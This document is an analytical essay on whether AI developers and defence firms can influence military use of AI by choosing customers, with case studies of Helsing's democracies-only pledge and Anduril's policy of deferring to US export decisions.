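# Whether AI developers can shape military use by choosing which governments and customers to serve

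## How choosing customers could give a company influence over military use

Customer screening means deciding, before a sale, which governments, firms or people may buy or use a product. Some companies that supply AI to armed forces describe it as a way to influence how those forces fight. Helsing, a German defence company, has pledged to sell only to democracies, and some developers of general-purpose AI models keep lists of the countries they will serve. Other companies hold that elected governments should choose the buyers. The disagreement rests on the factual claim that choosing customers changes what militaries ultimately do with AI, and this claim may be true only in some markets.

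The argument that AI companies can influence military use by choosing their customers starts with their ability to withhold technology that armed forces want. Private firms build most of this technology, and many of them sell mainly to civilians. On 1 May 2026 the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War) announced agreements to run the products of Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection on its classified networks, and it added Oracle a few hours later, as Breaking Defense reported in *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes suppliers ranging from established arms makers to small firms and technology companies new to the defence market. The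 Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, found in procurement data that a growing share of the Pentagon's AI spending goes to a handful of technology firms.

Unlike a missile, a general-purpose AI model has no fixed purpose. The program that summarises a hospital's records can also summarise intercepted messages, and it is hard to see what design change would allow the first use and prevent the second. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, suggest the word "omni-use" for such systems. In one of their examples, the American data-analysis company Palantir demonstrated a battlefield assistant that took in live data and proposed courses of action. Palantir had built it on an open-source language model from the research group EleutherAI, and Trusilo and Danks found no evidence that EleutherAI had designed the model for war.

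Developers train models to refuse certain requests. But Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that it is unattainable in practice to build a model that nobody can misuse or trick into ignoring its restrictions. Safeguards make misuse harder, and he recommends combining them with other defences, including checking who the users are.

Before delivery, a company cannot know everything a customer will ask of a model, but it knows who the customer is and can find out how that customer has behaved. A company that pledges to sell only to democracies is using a state's regime type (whether it is a democracy, an autocracy or something in between) to predict how it will behave. The prediction may be poor, but it uses information that no engineer could build into the product.

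A company's choice of customers has little effect on military use if the customers it turns away can buy the same thing from a competitor, or if it has no say in how the customers it accepts use the product.

### Whom to serve, on what terms, and when to stop

Technology companies sometimes argue that they cannot control their tools after release. *Anthropic's line in the sand* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, calls this only partly true, since companies choose their clients, contracts and safeguards and can sometimes cut off a client who misuses the technology. "Choosing customers" loosely covers all these decisions, but a company makes them at different times and with different knowledge, so it helps to consider them separately.

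A company first decides whom to serve, when it knows least about how the customer will eventually use its technology. It also has the most bargaining power then, because the customer doesn't have the technology yet.

A supplier can also try to limit military use through its contract terms. Many suppliers have a usage policy, the part of the contract that sets out what customers may not do with the product. A government may instead insist on "all lawful uses", which lets it use the product for anything the law allows, whatever the supplier's policy says. The Pentagon used similar words, "lawful operational use", when it announced its May 2026 agreements. The German broadcaster DW reported that the agreements left out Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, because of a dispute over safety restrictions on military use. A contract restriction is effective only if someone can notice a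 breach and is prepared to act on it.

A company's power to stop a military from using its product depends heavily on what it sells. The maker of a finished device can do little more than refuse spare parts and future orders, while a company that runs its model on its own servers can close an account. The arrangement that Goussac and Boulanin describe as "AI as a service" falls between these two. The supplier keeps updating the product, usually through a cloud platform. They write that, in Ukraine's experience, an advantage from AI can vanish within months as the enemy develops countermeasures. A military that loses its supplier may therefore keep the software but find it less useful over time. With open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement, the developer has no account to close and, for practical purposes, no way to refuse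 a customer.

### What export law decides for the company

Governments also influence the first of these decisions, because they control the export of dual-use goods, which are items, including software and technology, that have both civilian and military uses. A seller needs a licence to send such items to certain countries or buyers. The authorities want to know who will finally use the item (the end user) and what they will do with it (the end use).

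According to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the European Union keeps a list of controlled items that includes computers, electronics, sensors and telecommunications equipment. An unlisted item still needs a licence if the exporter intends it for military use in a country under an arms embargo. A general authorisation covers certain exports to ten friendly countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. The law therefore already ranks buyers, and the ranking can change. After the invasion of Ukraine, for example, the EU removed Russia from the destinations that its general authorisations cover.

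American law is more explicit about armed forces. Under *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, a rule of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), exporters need a licence to send a military user in Russia or Belarus anything that falls under US export regulations. For Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua and Venezuela, the requirement covers only listed items. Officials review applications for these five countries under a presumption of denial, and those for Russia and Belarus under a policy of denial with few exceptions beyond food and medicine. "Military end user" also includes national police and intelligence organisations, and anyone whose work supports a military end use. BIS publishes lists of such users but warns that they are incomplete for all seven countries, so the law also requires exporters to investigate buyers that aren't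 listed.

Export rules leave a good deal undecided. A licence permits a sale but does not require it, so a company can be stricter than the rules. A sale to the armed forces of the company's own country is not ordinarily an export. And an official who grants a licence judges a stated end use, which may be very different from what the buyer is doing two years later.

Hosted AI models fit these rules badly. People abroad can use a model while its weights, the numerical parameters it learned in training, stay on a server in the United States. As Reddie puts it, access to a capability crosses the border without possession of the technology. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone. Two weeks later the department began to ease the order by allowing a list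 of trusted firms and agencies to use Mythos 5. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the department had the authority to issue the order. BIS had earlier classified cloud computing as a service outside its export regulations, and users who prompt a model never receive its weights. A short-lived rule would have put model weights on the control list, but BIS rescinded it in May 2025. The text and code that models produce have had even less attention, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*.

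Policy is moving towards controlling access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in arms-embargoed countries, including China. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop buyers from getting around chip controls by renting machines in third countries. For a company that wants to choose its own customers, the June order matters more than the chip rule, because a single letter took that choice away from the company on a legal basis that was uncertain at the time.

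### Leverage and responsibility

Export law governs which customers a company may serve. The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights address the company's responsibility to people those customers might harm. They set a standard of conduct expected of all businesses, beyond compliance with national law, but do not themselves create legal liability. In armed conflict, the standard includes respecting international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and prisoners in war.

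Principle 19 centers on leverage, which its official commentary defines as "the ability to effect change in the wrongful practices" of whoever causes a harm. What a company should do depends first on its own part in the harm. If it causes the harm, it should stop. If it contributes, it should stop contributing and use its leverage to reduce whatever harm remains. The hardest case is when the company has not contributed but its product is still directly linked to the harm through a customer. The company should then weigh how much leverage it has, how crucial the relationship is to it, how severe the abuse is, and whether ending the relationship would itself damage human rights. If it has leverage, it should use it. If it doesn't, it should look for ways to gain some, such as offering the customer incentives or acting together with others, and consider ending the relationship only if that fails.

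On this reading, leverage comes from a relationship. If a company has never dealt with a military and the military does not need it, the company has no obvious way to change the military's conduct, however strictly it screens buyers. This weakens the simplest case for customer screening. But the commentary to Principle 17 advises companies to start examining risks as early as possible in a new relationship, because the structure of a contract can raise or lower those risks. A buyer that badly wants the product may accept conditions before signing that it would refuse later.

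Trusilo and Danks argue that developers who never meant to serve armed forces can still be responsible for a military use, but only if it was reasonably foreseeable. Someone who throws a rock at another person's head is similarly responsible for the injury even if they refused to think about it. They say the military potential of AI is now so widely known that no developer can claim to be surprised, which is their reply to the objection that we do not blame the maker of a hammer for what people do with it. They conclude that developers bear a *prima facie* responsibility for uses in conflict unless they take real steps to make such uses less likely.

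Trusilo and Danks propose three steps for developers. The first is to test what a system adds to its users' abilities, for example by comparing what college students and experienced commanders can do with it. The second is to put hidden watermarks in the weights and outputs, so that investigators can trace a misused model to its source. The third is to monitor use and report problems to a government-led clearinghouse. Trusilo and Danks do not include choosing customers, perhaps because they leave out systems built for security purposes and have in mind products that almost anyone can obtain.

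When a company supplies a model to an army, watermarks and monitoring can help only after delivery. A watermark in the weights is useful only to someone who can get access to the model, and monitoring requires seeing what users are doing. Both are likely to be especially hard on a classified network. Testing before release still helps, but the company then has to rely heavily on its choice of buyer and the terms of the contract.

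### A simple model of refusal

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates when refusing a customer does more good than serving it under conditions.

Suppose that supplying a certain military would cause an expected harm H. If the company refuses, another supplier steps in with probability r, and the replacement does a fraction q of the harm. The expected harm after a refusal is then H × r × q, so refusing prevents

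H × (1 − r × q).

With r = 0.9 and q = 0.8, r × q is 0.72, so refusing prevents 28% of H. If the company could instead prevent a fraction v of the harm by staying and setting terms, refusing would prevent more only when 1 − r × q is greater than v.

Suppose H is 100 units and refusing prevents 28 of them. In one case, the company installs its software on a classified network and has no further access to it. Its contract forbids certain uses, but nobody outside the military can check compliance, so the terms prevent perhaps a tenth of the harm (v = 0.1). Staying then prevents only 10 units, and the company should refuse. In another case, the company runs the service itself, can detect abuse, and can suspend the account under its contract. If that prevents 40% of the harm (v = 0.4), staying prevents 40 units and is the better choice.

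The result depends heavily on r. For a specialised product with few rivals, where r is 0.3, refusing prevents 76 units of harm, more than either version of staying. But refusing can also increase harm. If r is 0.9 and a less careful competitor would do 1.2 times as much harm as the original company, r × q is 1.08 and refusing adds 8 units.

In practice, a high r tends to bring a low v. A supplier gets good terms partly because it can threaten to leave, and that threat is weak if a replacement is waiting. The company may then be unable either to deprive a customer of the technology by refusing to supply it or to restrain that customer by staying. Joint action, which Principle 19 mentions, is one way to avoid this. If several suppliers insist on the same limits, r falls for all of them.

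The model so far includes only harm, but armed forces also defend people. According to Goussac and Boulanin, Ukraine obtained its AI-enabled drones and other military AI mainly from abroad early in the war with Russia, through donations and by buying and adapting commercial systems. It later moved towards domestic production, though still mostly with foreign components. A supplier that refused every military would have refused Ukraine's. In the classified network example, if supplying also brings a benefit worth 70 units, and a replacement would deliver 80% of that benefit, refusing forfeits 70 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or 19.6 units. This reduces the net gain from refusing from 28 units to 8.4, which is less than the 10 units gained by staying, provided that the contract terms don't reduce the benefit.

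Nobody knows these quantities in advance, and the model also leaves out the company's responsibility for its own conduct, which many people would put first. Principle 19 does not list whether a rival would have made the sale as a factor, and a company that contributes to abuse should end its contribution regardless. A company can reasonably refuse a sale on that ground even when it expects the military to lose nothing. It is then making a claim about its own conduct, and it would need other evidence to claim that it influenced the military's conduct.

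### Four questions for each case

If export law already required a company to refuse a sale, or a government compelled it to sell, the outcome is weak evidence of how much influence company policy has, because the company was not free to choose. A company can also be only partly free, as when it may legally decline a sale but expects its government to punish it for doing so.

Substitution, which the model represents with r and q, means that a refused buyer gets an equivalent product elsewhere or builds its own. For general-purpose models, the Pentagon's eight agreements suggest that r is high, at least for a rich and friendly customer. In 2024, Trusilo and Danks expected the models behind the military AI of the time to be available to almost anyone as open source within two or three years. If they were right, some refused buyers would need no seller. A buyer may also get the product it was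 denied through resale, smuggling, a front company or rented access. This is called diversion, and when it fully succeeds, the refusal has prevented nothing.

A company can't enforce its terms or know when to stop supplying a customer unless it has some view of how the customer uses its product. Secrecy is normal in military work, so well-intentioned companies often fail for this reason. Visibility also carries a risk, because a supplier that can watch a military's operations gains a kind of power over them that voters never gave it. Reddie has a related worry that firms acting as "de facto gatekeepers" may have commercial incentives that don't match the public interest.

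A company that refuses to serve a customer can later change its mind. Afina (2023), in *How to deal with military AI's Oppenheimer moment*, observes that Palantir claims never to have had dealings in Russia, and that nothing prevents it from having them in future unless a contract says so. US export rules already restrict sales to Russian forces, but her point holds for the many buyers whom the law allows. Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war*, written with the Dutch peace organisation PAX, lists among its main findings that companies have abandoned their own ethical and legal red lines. Contract clauses can bind a company for a while, but Afina considers such case-by-case solutions neither sustainable nor reliable, and wants regulation instead.

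## Helsing: selling only to democracies

Gundbert Scherf, Torsten Reil and Niklas Köhler founded Helsing in Munich in 2021 with the tagline "Artificial intelligence to protect democracies". According to a company profile by Contrary Research, Helsing sells only to democracies and focuses on European members of NATO. Reil attributes his motives partly to the 2018 protest by Google employees against a Pentagon contract. He believed that open societies had to be able to protect themselves, and wondered who would do the work if the best engineers refused.

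Helsing's own wording is softer. In its June 2026 entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, the company says it is committed to protecting "our democracies". This purpose doesn't rule out any customer, since a company could protect Germany and also sell to a monarchy. Helsing comes closest to a published rule in *Dedication To Mission*, a statement on its website, where it says it puts "particular emphasis on determining the democracies we work with".

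Helsing's known customers mostly fit its policy of selling only to democracies. Contrary Research listed Germany, Ukraine and Estonia in 2025, and the law firm Sorainen describes a subsidiary, Helsing Estonia, that is meant to supply the Baltic forces. A British government committee confirmed in *Advice Letter James Heappey Senior Advisor Helsing Limited* that Helsing also has contracts with the Ministry of Defence. The committee was reviewing a former armed forces minister's job with the company. Japan may become a customer too. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Europe’s defence-AI champion Helsing is using Rakuten* that the Japanese army was testing a Helsing drone in the field, with the e-commerce group Rakuten as broker.

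Ukraine has used Helsing's weapons most. By mid-2025 the company had delivered 1,950 of 4,000 HF-1 strike drones, and several Ukrainian units had flown them in combat, according to Ukrinform's *Combat AI from Europe*. Helsing planned to follow them with 6,000 of its newer HX-2, a 12-kilogram drone that destroys itself on impact. Germany is further behind. Höller (2026) reported in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* that the HX-2 passed live-fire trials there in November 2026 but has yet to complete qualification, and that the army plans to begin equipping its brigade in Lithuania in 2027. Germany's firm orders so far cover only the qualification phase, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026).

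Helsing also sells software. It is adding an AI system for identifying radar signals to the Eurofighter, and its Centaur program has flown a Swedish Gripen E fighter in tests. In June 2026 Germany was preparing a €580 million contract for software to connect its combat aircraft and drones (Stan, 2026, *Helsing lands Germany's €580M combat-cloud contract*).

### From an index to a judgement

Helsing at first used a published democracy index, which Contrary Research identifies as the Economist's. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) compiles that index. It scores each country from 0 to 10 in five categories and averages the results: elections, the functioning of government, political participation, political culture and civil liberties. EIU calls countries that score above 8 full democracies, those above 6 flawed democracies, those above 4 hybrid regimes and the rest authoritarian regimes.

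According to Contrary Research, the index could not settle whether countries in the "gray zone" counted as democracies, or capture the moral standards a country holds itself to in a conflict. The second failure is more basic. A better cut-off would not have fixed it, because none of EIU's five categories measures how an army picks its targets or treats its prisoners.

Helsing now says it has "quantitative and qualitative guidelines" for thinking about potential customer countries. It says many decisions are straightforward and some need more context. In a podcast interview, 20VC's *Torsten Reil, Helsing Founder* (2024), Reil described the index as a tool the company was using at the time, according to an automatic summary, Video Highlight's *Torsten Reil, Helsing Founder*. He named North Korea and China as clear exclusions and said other countries were harder. Helsing probably kept the index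 as one of its quantitative guidelines and added judgement to it.

Helsing's staff contribute to that judgement through regular ethics workshops, where they work through difficult cases, including some that have not yet come up. In the same summary, Reil argues that the workshops are useful because people with different political views notice things the founders would miss. The workshops are only advisory, and the co-founders make the final decision on each country.

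Helsing has disclosed that this process exists but very little about how it works. It has not released the criteria, their weights, any cut-off score, a list of approved or rejected countries, or a record of past decisions. Its ethics statement promises that internal processes will be "transparent and standardised", but only insiders can tell whether they are. The people who decide whether a sale is acceptable are also among those who would profit from it. Employees provide some check on these decisions. Helsing says nearly every job candidate asks about ethics, and it can't easily ignore their concerns because it competes with American technology firms for AI researchers.

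### Six states and two cut-off points

A seller deciding by index alone in early 2025 could have set its cut-off at 6, where EIU's flawed democracies begin, or more strictly at 7. It could also have consulted V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. V-Dem counts a country as a democracy if it holds free and fair multiparty elections and scores above 0.5 on an electoral index that runs from 0 to 1. The table uses both organisations' assessments for 2024, with EIU's scores rounded.

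| State | EIU score | Cut-off at 6 | Cut-off at 7 | V-Dem category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 7.8 | sell | sell | democracy |
| Poland | 7.4 | sell | sell | democracy |
| India | 7.3 | sell | sell | autocracy |
| Hungary | 6.5 | sell | refuse | autocracy |
| Ukraine | 4.9 | refuse | refuse | autocracy |
| United Arab Emirates | 3.1 | refuse | refuse | autocracy |

Whether a seller counts Hungary as a democracy depends on the cut-off it chooses. For India, it depends on the index. India passes both of EIU's cut-offs but fails V-Dem's, partly because the two indices combine their components differently. EIU takes a simple average, so strong elections can make up for weak civil liberties, and a country that scores 9 for one and 5 for the other does as well as a country that scores 7 for both. V-Dem's formula partly multiplies its components, so a low value for press freedom or freedom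 of association pulls down the whole score. Neither method is wrong, so a seller that wanted India's business could choose EIU's index.

Ukraine has used Helsing's weapons in war more than any other customer, yet it fails every test in the table. Helsing therefore cannot have applied a cut-off of 6 mechanically. Lowering the cut-off to 4 would admit Ukraine, but also every other hybrid regime, including Turkey. Ukraine does badly partly because of the war, since its law doesn't allow national elections under martial law. The obvious case for supplying Ukraine is that Russia invaded it, which no democracy index measures.

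Countries' scores also change from year to year. In EIU's figures for 2025, France returned to the full democracies after being rated a flawed one, and Romania rose back out of the hybrid regime category, as Democracy Without Borders reported. A seller with a cut-off of 6 would have dropped Romania, an EU and NATO member, and taken it back a year later. India and Ukraine both declined. EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) describes the countries in the top and bottom quarters as extremely stable, so most of the movement is in the middle, where a seller most needs guidance.

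A precise cut-off also doesn't account for the uncertainty in the scores, which V-Dem reports as 95% credibility intervals. A cut-off of 0.5 would approve a hypothetical country that scores 0.52 with an interval from 0.46 to 0.58, although its true score could be below 0.5. The two organisations also disagree about the global trend in democracy. EIU found that nearly three quarters of countries had held steady or improved, while V-Dem concluded that the democratic gains of the past 50 years were almost entirely gone, as Semafor noted.

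### Does regime type predict conduct in war?

The argument for choosing customers by regime type depends on a working democracy's ability to respond to abuse. Courts can rule an operation unlawful, journalists can expose it, and voters can remove the government responsible. V-Dem's liberal democracy index comes closest to measuring this ability. It covers civil liberties, the rule of law, an independent judiciary and limits on executive power, as well as elections, according to Our World in Data's *Liberal democracy index* (2026). A seller that accepts the argument should probably use this index rather than one that gives political participation the same weight as civil liberties.

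The Abu Ghraib scandal shows both the strength and the limits of this kind of correction. In 2004 American journalists published photographs of US soldiers abusing prisoners in Iraq, and courts martial later convicted eleven soldiers. The same sequence is hard to imagine in Russia. But correction came only after the abuse, it depended on leaked pictures, and no senior commander went to prison. Abuses involving military AI may be harder for journalists to uncover, because much of the evidence would be in classified logs. Voters are also a weak safeguard for foreigners, who suffer the harm but cannot vote.

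Research on past wars partly supports choosing customers by regime type. James Morrow, in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), found that democracies bound by a treaty on conduct in war tended to comply with it better than other states did. Alexander Downes, in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006), found that states attack civilians when they grow desperate in long wars of attrition, and that democracies are no less likely to do so. These findings suggest that a seller should also ask which treaties a buyer has ratified and what kind of war it is fighting.

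Israel passes both EIU cut-offs and V-Dem's test. Yet in its 2025 arms export report, the GKKE (2025), a joint body of Germany's Catholic and Protestant churches, asked the government not to approve exports of any weapons that Israel could use in Gaza until the situation there was stable enough and there was no longer a clear risk of serious violations of humanitarian law. The churches were judging conduct and the likely use of a particular weapon, which a test of regime type does not measure.

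Helsing's reply to this objection, set out in its ethics statement, is that open societies should develop these technologies themselves and that companies should "give sovereign democracies control over the ethical decisions and trade-offs involved". This is a reasonable view of who has the authority to decide, but it does not settle what the company should do when an approved democracy uses that control badly. Reil seems to accept that this problem exists. In the summary of his interview, he says that a conflict can turn an acceptable customer into a problematic one, and that the company has a responsibility to work through such cases instead of relying only on export law.

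A government can also change after delivery. V-Dem's liberal democracy score for the United States fell by 0.18 in a single year, a decline covered in a chapter of V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026). The United Kingdom, a Helsing customer, and Italy were among ten countries that V-Dem newly identified as becoming less democratic, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies, with U.S. decline “unprecedented”*. Britain remains a democracy, and a falling score is far from evidence that its army commits abuses, but a seller needs to decide in advance how much less democratic a customer can become before it stops supplying them. Helsing has published no such threshold. Stopping supply would also limit a customer's use of strike drones, which are used up when fired, more than its use of software it already has.

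The United Arab Emirates raises the opposite problem, because an undemocratic state can be the victim of an attack. Nearly 3,000 missiles and drones targeted the country during six months of conflict between the United States and Iran, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East war a boon for UAE defence giant with global ambitions* (2026). A strict rule of selling only to democracies would deny it equipment for shooting them down as well as equipment for attacking others. The GKKE would still oppose such sales, arguing that arms exports to the Gulf monarchies help them repress their own people and fuel an arms build-up across the region. That argument is persuasive for surveillance tools and strike drones, but much less so for an interceptor that can do little except destroy incoming drones.

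Helsing's ethics statement does not address self-defence by non-democracies. Reil's stated goal of making Europe safer is a reason to put European customers first, but it does not show that every other government would misuse the company's products. Assessing each product separately, with looser rules for defensive equipment, would answer this objection better than moving the cut-off for which governments Helsing serves.

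### What a refusal costs under German law

The German government also influences which countries Helsing sells to. Germany's constitution requires companies to get the federal government's permission to make, transport or sell weapons of war, and companies have no right to receive it. Under its political guidelines, the government usually allows exports to the EU, NATO and four countries it treats like NATO members (Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Switzerland). It should not approve exports of weapons of war to other countries unless Germany's foreign or security interests justify an exception. The government has made an exception for Ukraine.

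This official ranking looks a lot like Helsing's customer list. Germany, Britain and Estonia are in NATO, and Japan is on the short list of countries treated as equivalent to members. Because of this overlap, the pledge costs Helsing little. Suppose a contract with an undemocratic state would earn €100 million in profit, but there is a 90% chance that the German government would block it. A seller that declines to bid gives up an expected €10 million and saves the cost of a long licence application.

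Helsing's policy resembles one reportedly adopted in 2016 by Heckler and Koch, a German maker of rifles and pistols. The company decided to stop selling to undemocratic and corrupt states, partly because permits for such sales had become so hard to get. Since the decision also suited its business interests, it is weak evidence of what the company would have done if permits had been easy to get. Its earlier exports also show that a licence does not guarantee where weapons end up. In 2019 a Stuttgart court ordered the company to forfeit about €3.7 million over assault rifles it had exported to Mexico with false end-use papers. The rifles had reached Mexican states for which the German government had not approved them.

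But German law leaves some room for a company to be stricter. The GKKE is asking the government to end arms exports to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, so Berlin presumably still allows some. European makers of counter-drone equipment are winning early orders in the Middle East while procurement at home moves slowly, according to Shephard's *Europe risks losing control of CUAS production capacity as manufacturers look abroad*. Helsing's apparent absence from that market could reflect its pledge, or the company could already have as much European work as it can handle.

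Ethics alone would have decided a case only if a government wanted to buy, Berlin would have granted the licence, and Helsing refused. No documented case of this kind has come to light. The exclusions Reil names don't qualify, because no German company could lawfully arm North Korea, and the EU has had an arms embargo on China since 1989. Companies rarely publicise business they turn down, and governments have little reason to mention being refused, so there may have been cases that outsiders don't know about.

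The pledge has not visibly hurt Helsing's finances either. The company raised $1.8 billion in July 2026 at a valuation of $18 billion, and said investors had wanted far more shares than it offered (Singsit, 2026, *Defence AI company Helsing hits $18bn valuation in $1.8bn Series E*). Because European governments are rearming, a supplier can grow very quickly while selling only to democracies. The pledge would be harder to keep if European defence budgets shrank.

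A refusal by Helsing would probably have little effect on the United Arab Emirates as well. Its state-owned arms maker, EDGE, builds its own drones and missiles. Adamowski (2026) reported in *Ukraine could lift arms-exports ban this year as would-be buyers line up* that Gulf states could also be among the first large buyers of Ukrainian air-defence technology if Kyiv lifts its export ban. Another supplier would therefore be likely to replace Helsing. A refusal might keep Helsing from taking part in any abuse, but it would be unlikely to prevent much of it.

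### Influence over the customers it accepts

Helsing's clearest documented refusal on moral grounds concerns a feature of its HX-2 drone. In July 2025 Simon Brünjes, who runs the company's drone work in Ukraine, told reporters that the HX-2 could technically find and strike a target on its own after losing contact with its operator. Helsing had chosen not to give Ukrainian forces that function. If the drone loses its signal before a human has approved the strike, it returns to the last point of contact and waits for a new decision. Once the operator has approved a target, it can complete the attack without a connection.

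Brünjes wanted a person to make the decision in such cases because he had seen targets near the front that were also close to kindergartens and civilian traffic, according to Resilience Media's *How Helsing Sees the World* (2025). This limit affects how an army fights, which approving Ukraine as a customer could not do in the same way. It also arose from Helsing's working relationship with Ukraine. Helsing provides training and service there and says that it responds to battlefield changes about every two weeks, so it sees more of how its drones perform than most suppliers do. Ukraine also depends on those updates, which gives Helsing some leverage.

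Helsing has given Germany's procurement office the source code for the first release of a state-owned mission system for uncrewed combat aircraft, according to Großwald's *Helsing Hands BAAINBw the MissionOSBw Source Code* (2026). Helsing says that customers control the data and operations on its new Clarity platform, which organises battlefield information for human review, according to EconoTimes' *Helsing Launches Battlefield AI Platform With Human Review of Targets*. Both arrangements fulfil Helsing's promise to leave ethical decisions to democracies, but they would make it harder for the company to notice or stop misuse. The German army also has another potential drone supplier, the Berlin company Stark, whose Virtus passed the same trials as Helsing's HX-2.

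Since 2021, there has been no sign that Helsing has dropped its pledge to sell only to democracies, but little besides the founders' decisions holds the company to it. Reil has said that the founders will never sell the company to another firm because it needs to stay independent, though he did not rule out a stock market listing. The limit on autonomous strikes looks less secure. Brünjes said that a full-scale war with Russia or China would be "a different question", because a side that held back on moral grounds might lose to one that did not.

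## Anduril: leaving the choice of buyers to the US government

Palmer Luckey thinks company founders should not make the kind of decision that Helsing's founders make. He started the American weapons company Anduril in 2017 with several former Palantir executives. It sells uncrewed aircraft, submarines and attack drones, along with Lattice, the AI software that connects them. Luckey's rule is to sell where the US government allows it and nowhere else. In March 2026, after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, he told the New York Post that anyone who wants a defence company to restrict its customers more than the law requires wants a "corporatocracy", with executives in de facto control of US foreign policy (Angelo, 2026, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*).

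Luckey explained his reasoning more fully in a podcast interview, Pirate Wires' *Palmer Luckey & Mike Solana On The Future of War* (2024). He said that US law forbids selling weapons to North Korea or China and that he would go to prison for doing it, so his own opinion of those governments doesn't matter. He thinks it shouldn't, because if executives decided for themselves, one might refuse to sell to North Korea while another agreed, whereas officials who choose badly can at least lose an election.

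When later asked whether he would sell weapons to North Korea, Luckey answered, "If the U.S. asks me to, yes", according to Fortune's *Anduril founder Palmer Luckey wants to arm the U.S.’s allies* (2026). He also said he would never promise to do something the US wouldn't do. An ally that buys from Anduril therefore has no assurance from the company that supplies would continue if the US government turned against that ally.

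Luckey said in the podcast that he had founded Anduril to defend the West, that some countries are better than others, and that the company would side with the better ones. This is close to Helsing's stated purpose. But if he and the US government disagreed about a buyer, his rule would require him to follow the government's judgement.

### How Washington approves a weapons export

A foreign government can buy American weapons in two main ways. Under Foreign Military Sales, it buys from the US government, which buys from the manufacturer. The buyer sends a request, the State Department decides whether to approve it, and the Pentagon draws up a letter of offer and acceptance that sets the price and conditions. In a direct commercial sale, the buyer negotiates with the company, which then applies to the State Department for a licence. Luckey overstated the role of Foreign Military Sales when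 he told Pirate Wires that nearly everything made only for military use goes through it. In the 2024 fiscal year the State Department authorised about $200 billion of direct commercial sales and about $118 billion of Foreign Military Sales.

The administration must notify Congress of large sales by either route. Congress can pass a resolution to block a sale, but the president can veto it, so in practice opponents need two-thirds majorities in both chambers. In 2019 both chambers voted to block sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. President Trump vetoed the resolutions, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

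Buyers must agree to use the weapons only for permitted purposes, such as self-defence, and not to pass them on without American consent. After the sale, the Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme checks on buyers in Foreign Military Sales, and the State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks on buyers in commercial sales. These checks reveal little about how an army fights. In a 2022 report on Central America, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that Golden Sentry was designed to protect American technology, not to verify that recipients used equipment as intended. Guatemala had driven donated American jeeps past the US embassy in a show of force.

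A separate statute, the Leahy law, bars US assistance to military units credibly accused of gross human rights violations. It doesn't cover weapons a government buys with its own money, so it restrains poor aid recipients more than rich buyers.

### Australia, Taiwan and the Emirates

Australia is the easiest case for Luckey's rule, because the US government has already approved most of what Australia might want to buy. Since September 2024 an exemption tied to the AUKUS defence pact has let approved companies and agencies in the United States, Australia and Britain trade many military items without individual licences. A year later Australia ordered a fleet of Ghost Sharks, large uncrewed submarines that Anduril builds in Sydney, for A$1.7 billion. Helsing's rule would also have allowed this sale.

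The State Department approved the sale of up to 291 of Anduril's Altius 600M-V attack drones to Taiwan in June 2024. The first batch arrived in August 2025 (O'Connor, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026, *Weekly Arms Update*), and Anduril had delivered all 291 by the following March. A company representative told the Taipei Times (2026) that further deliveries depended on a signed letter of acceptance. GovConExec reported that Anduril also has an agreement with Taiwan's state weapons institute and has connected Lattice to the institute's systems.

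A much larger American package for Taiwan, worth $14 billion, was still waiting for Trump's approval in September 2026. Trump had called the package a "very good negotiating chip" after meeting Xi Jinping in May. According to The Korea Herald's *US defense firm Anduril says Taiwan arms sale delay affects business* (2026), Luckey said the delay was affecting Anduril's business, but he defended Trump's need to weigh the consequences, including possible Chinese limits on rare earths. Newsday reported that the acting Navy secretary had told a Senate committee that the US was delaying some foreign sales because its military needed the munitions for the war with Iran. Neither reason for delay concerns how Taiwan is governed or how its army would behave.

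Arming Taiwan also exposed Anduril to Chinese retaliation, even though the company leaves the choice of buyers to the US government. In December 2025, a week after Washington announced an earlier arms package worth more than $10 billion, China imposed sanctions on 20 American defence companies and 10 executives, including Luckey. Fortune (2025) reported that China froze the executives' assets there and barred them from entering the country.

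Luckey's rule and Helsing's lead to opposite decisions about the United Arab Emirates. On 13 November 2025 Anduril announced a joint venture with EDGE, the Emirati state arms group, to build autonomous systems in the country. Their first product is Omen, a drone about ten feet tall that takes off from its tail and then flies like an aeroplane, and the Emirates ordered 50. EDGE is to invest nearly $200 million, on top of the $850 million that Anduril says it has spent on the underlying technology. The partners aim to reach full-rate production by the end of 2028. At the time of the announcement, they were still finalising the arrangements and seeking the required American and Emirati approvals.

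The venture gives the Emirates more than 50 Omen aircraft and gives EDGE access to Anduril's continually updated Lattice software. The partners plan to export from a factory in the Emirates, and Anduril's plant in Ohio would fill only American orders. Omen is dual-use, and export controls would apply if the partners fitted it with military mission systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Anduril, EDGE ink joint venture for drone sales* (2025).

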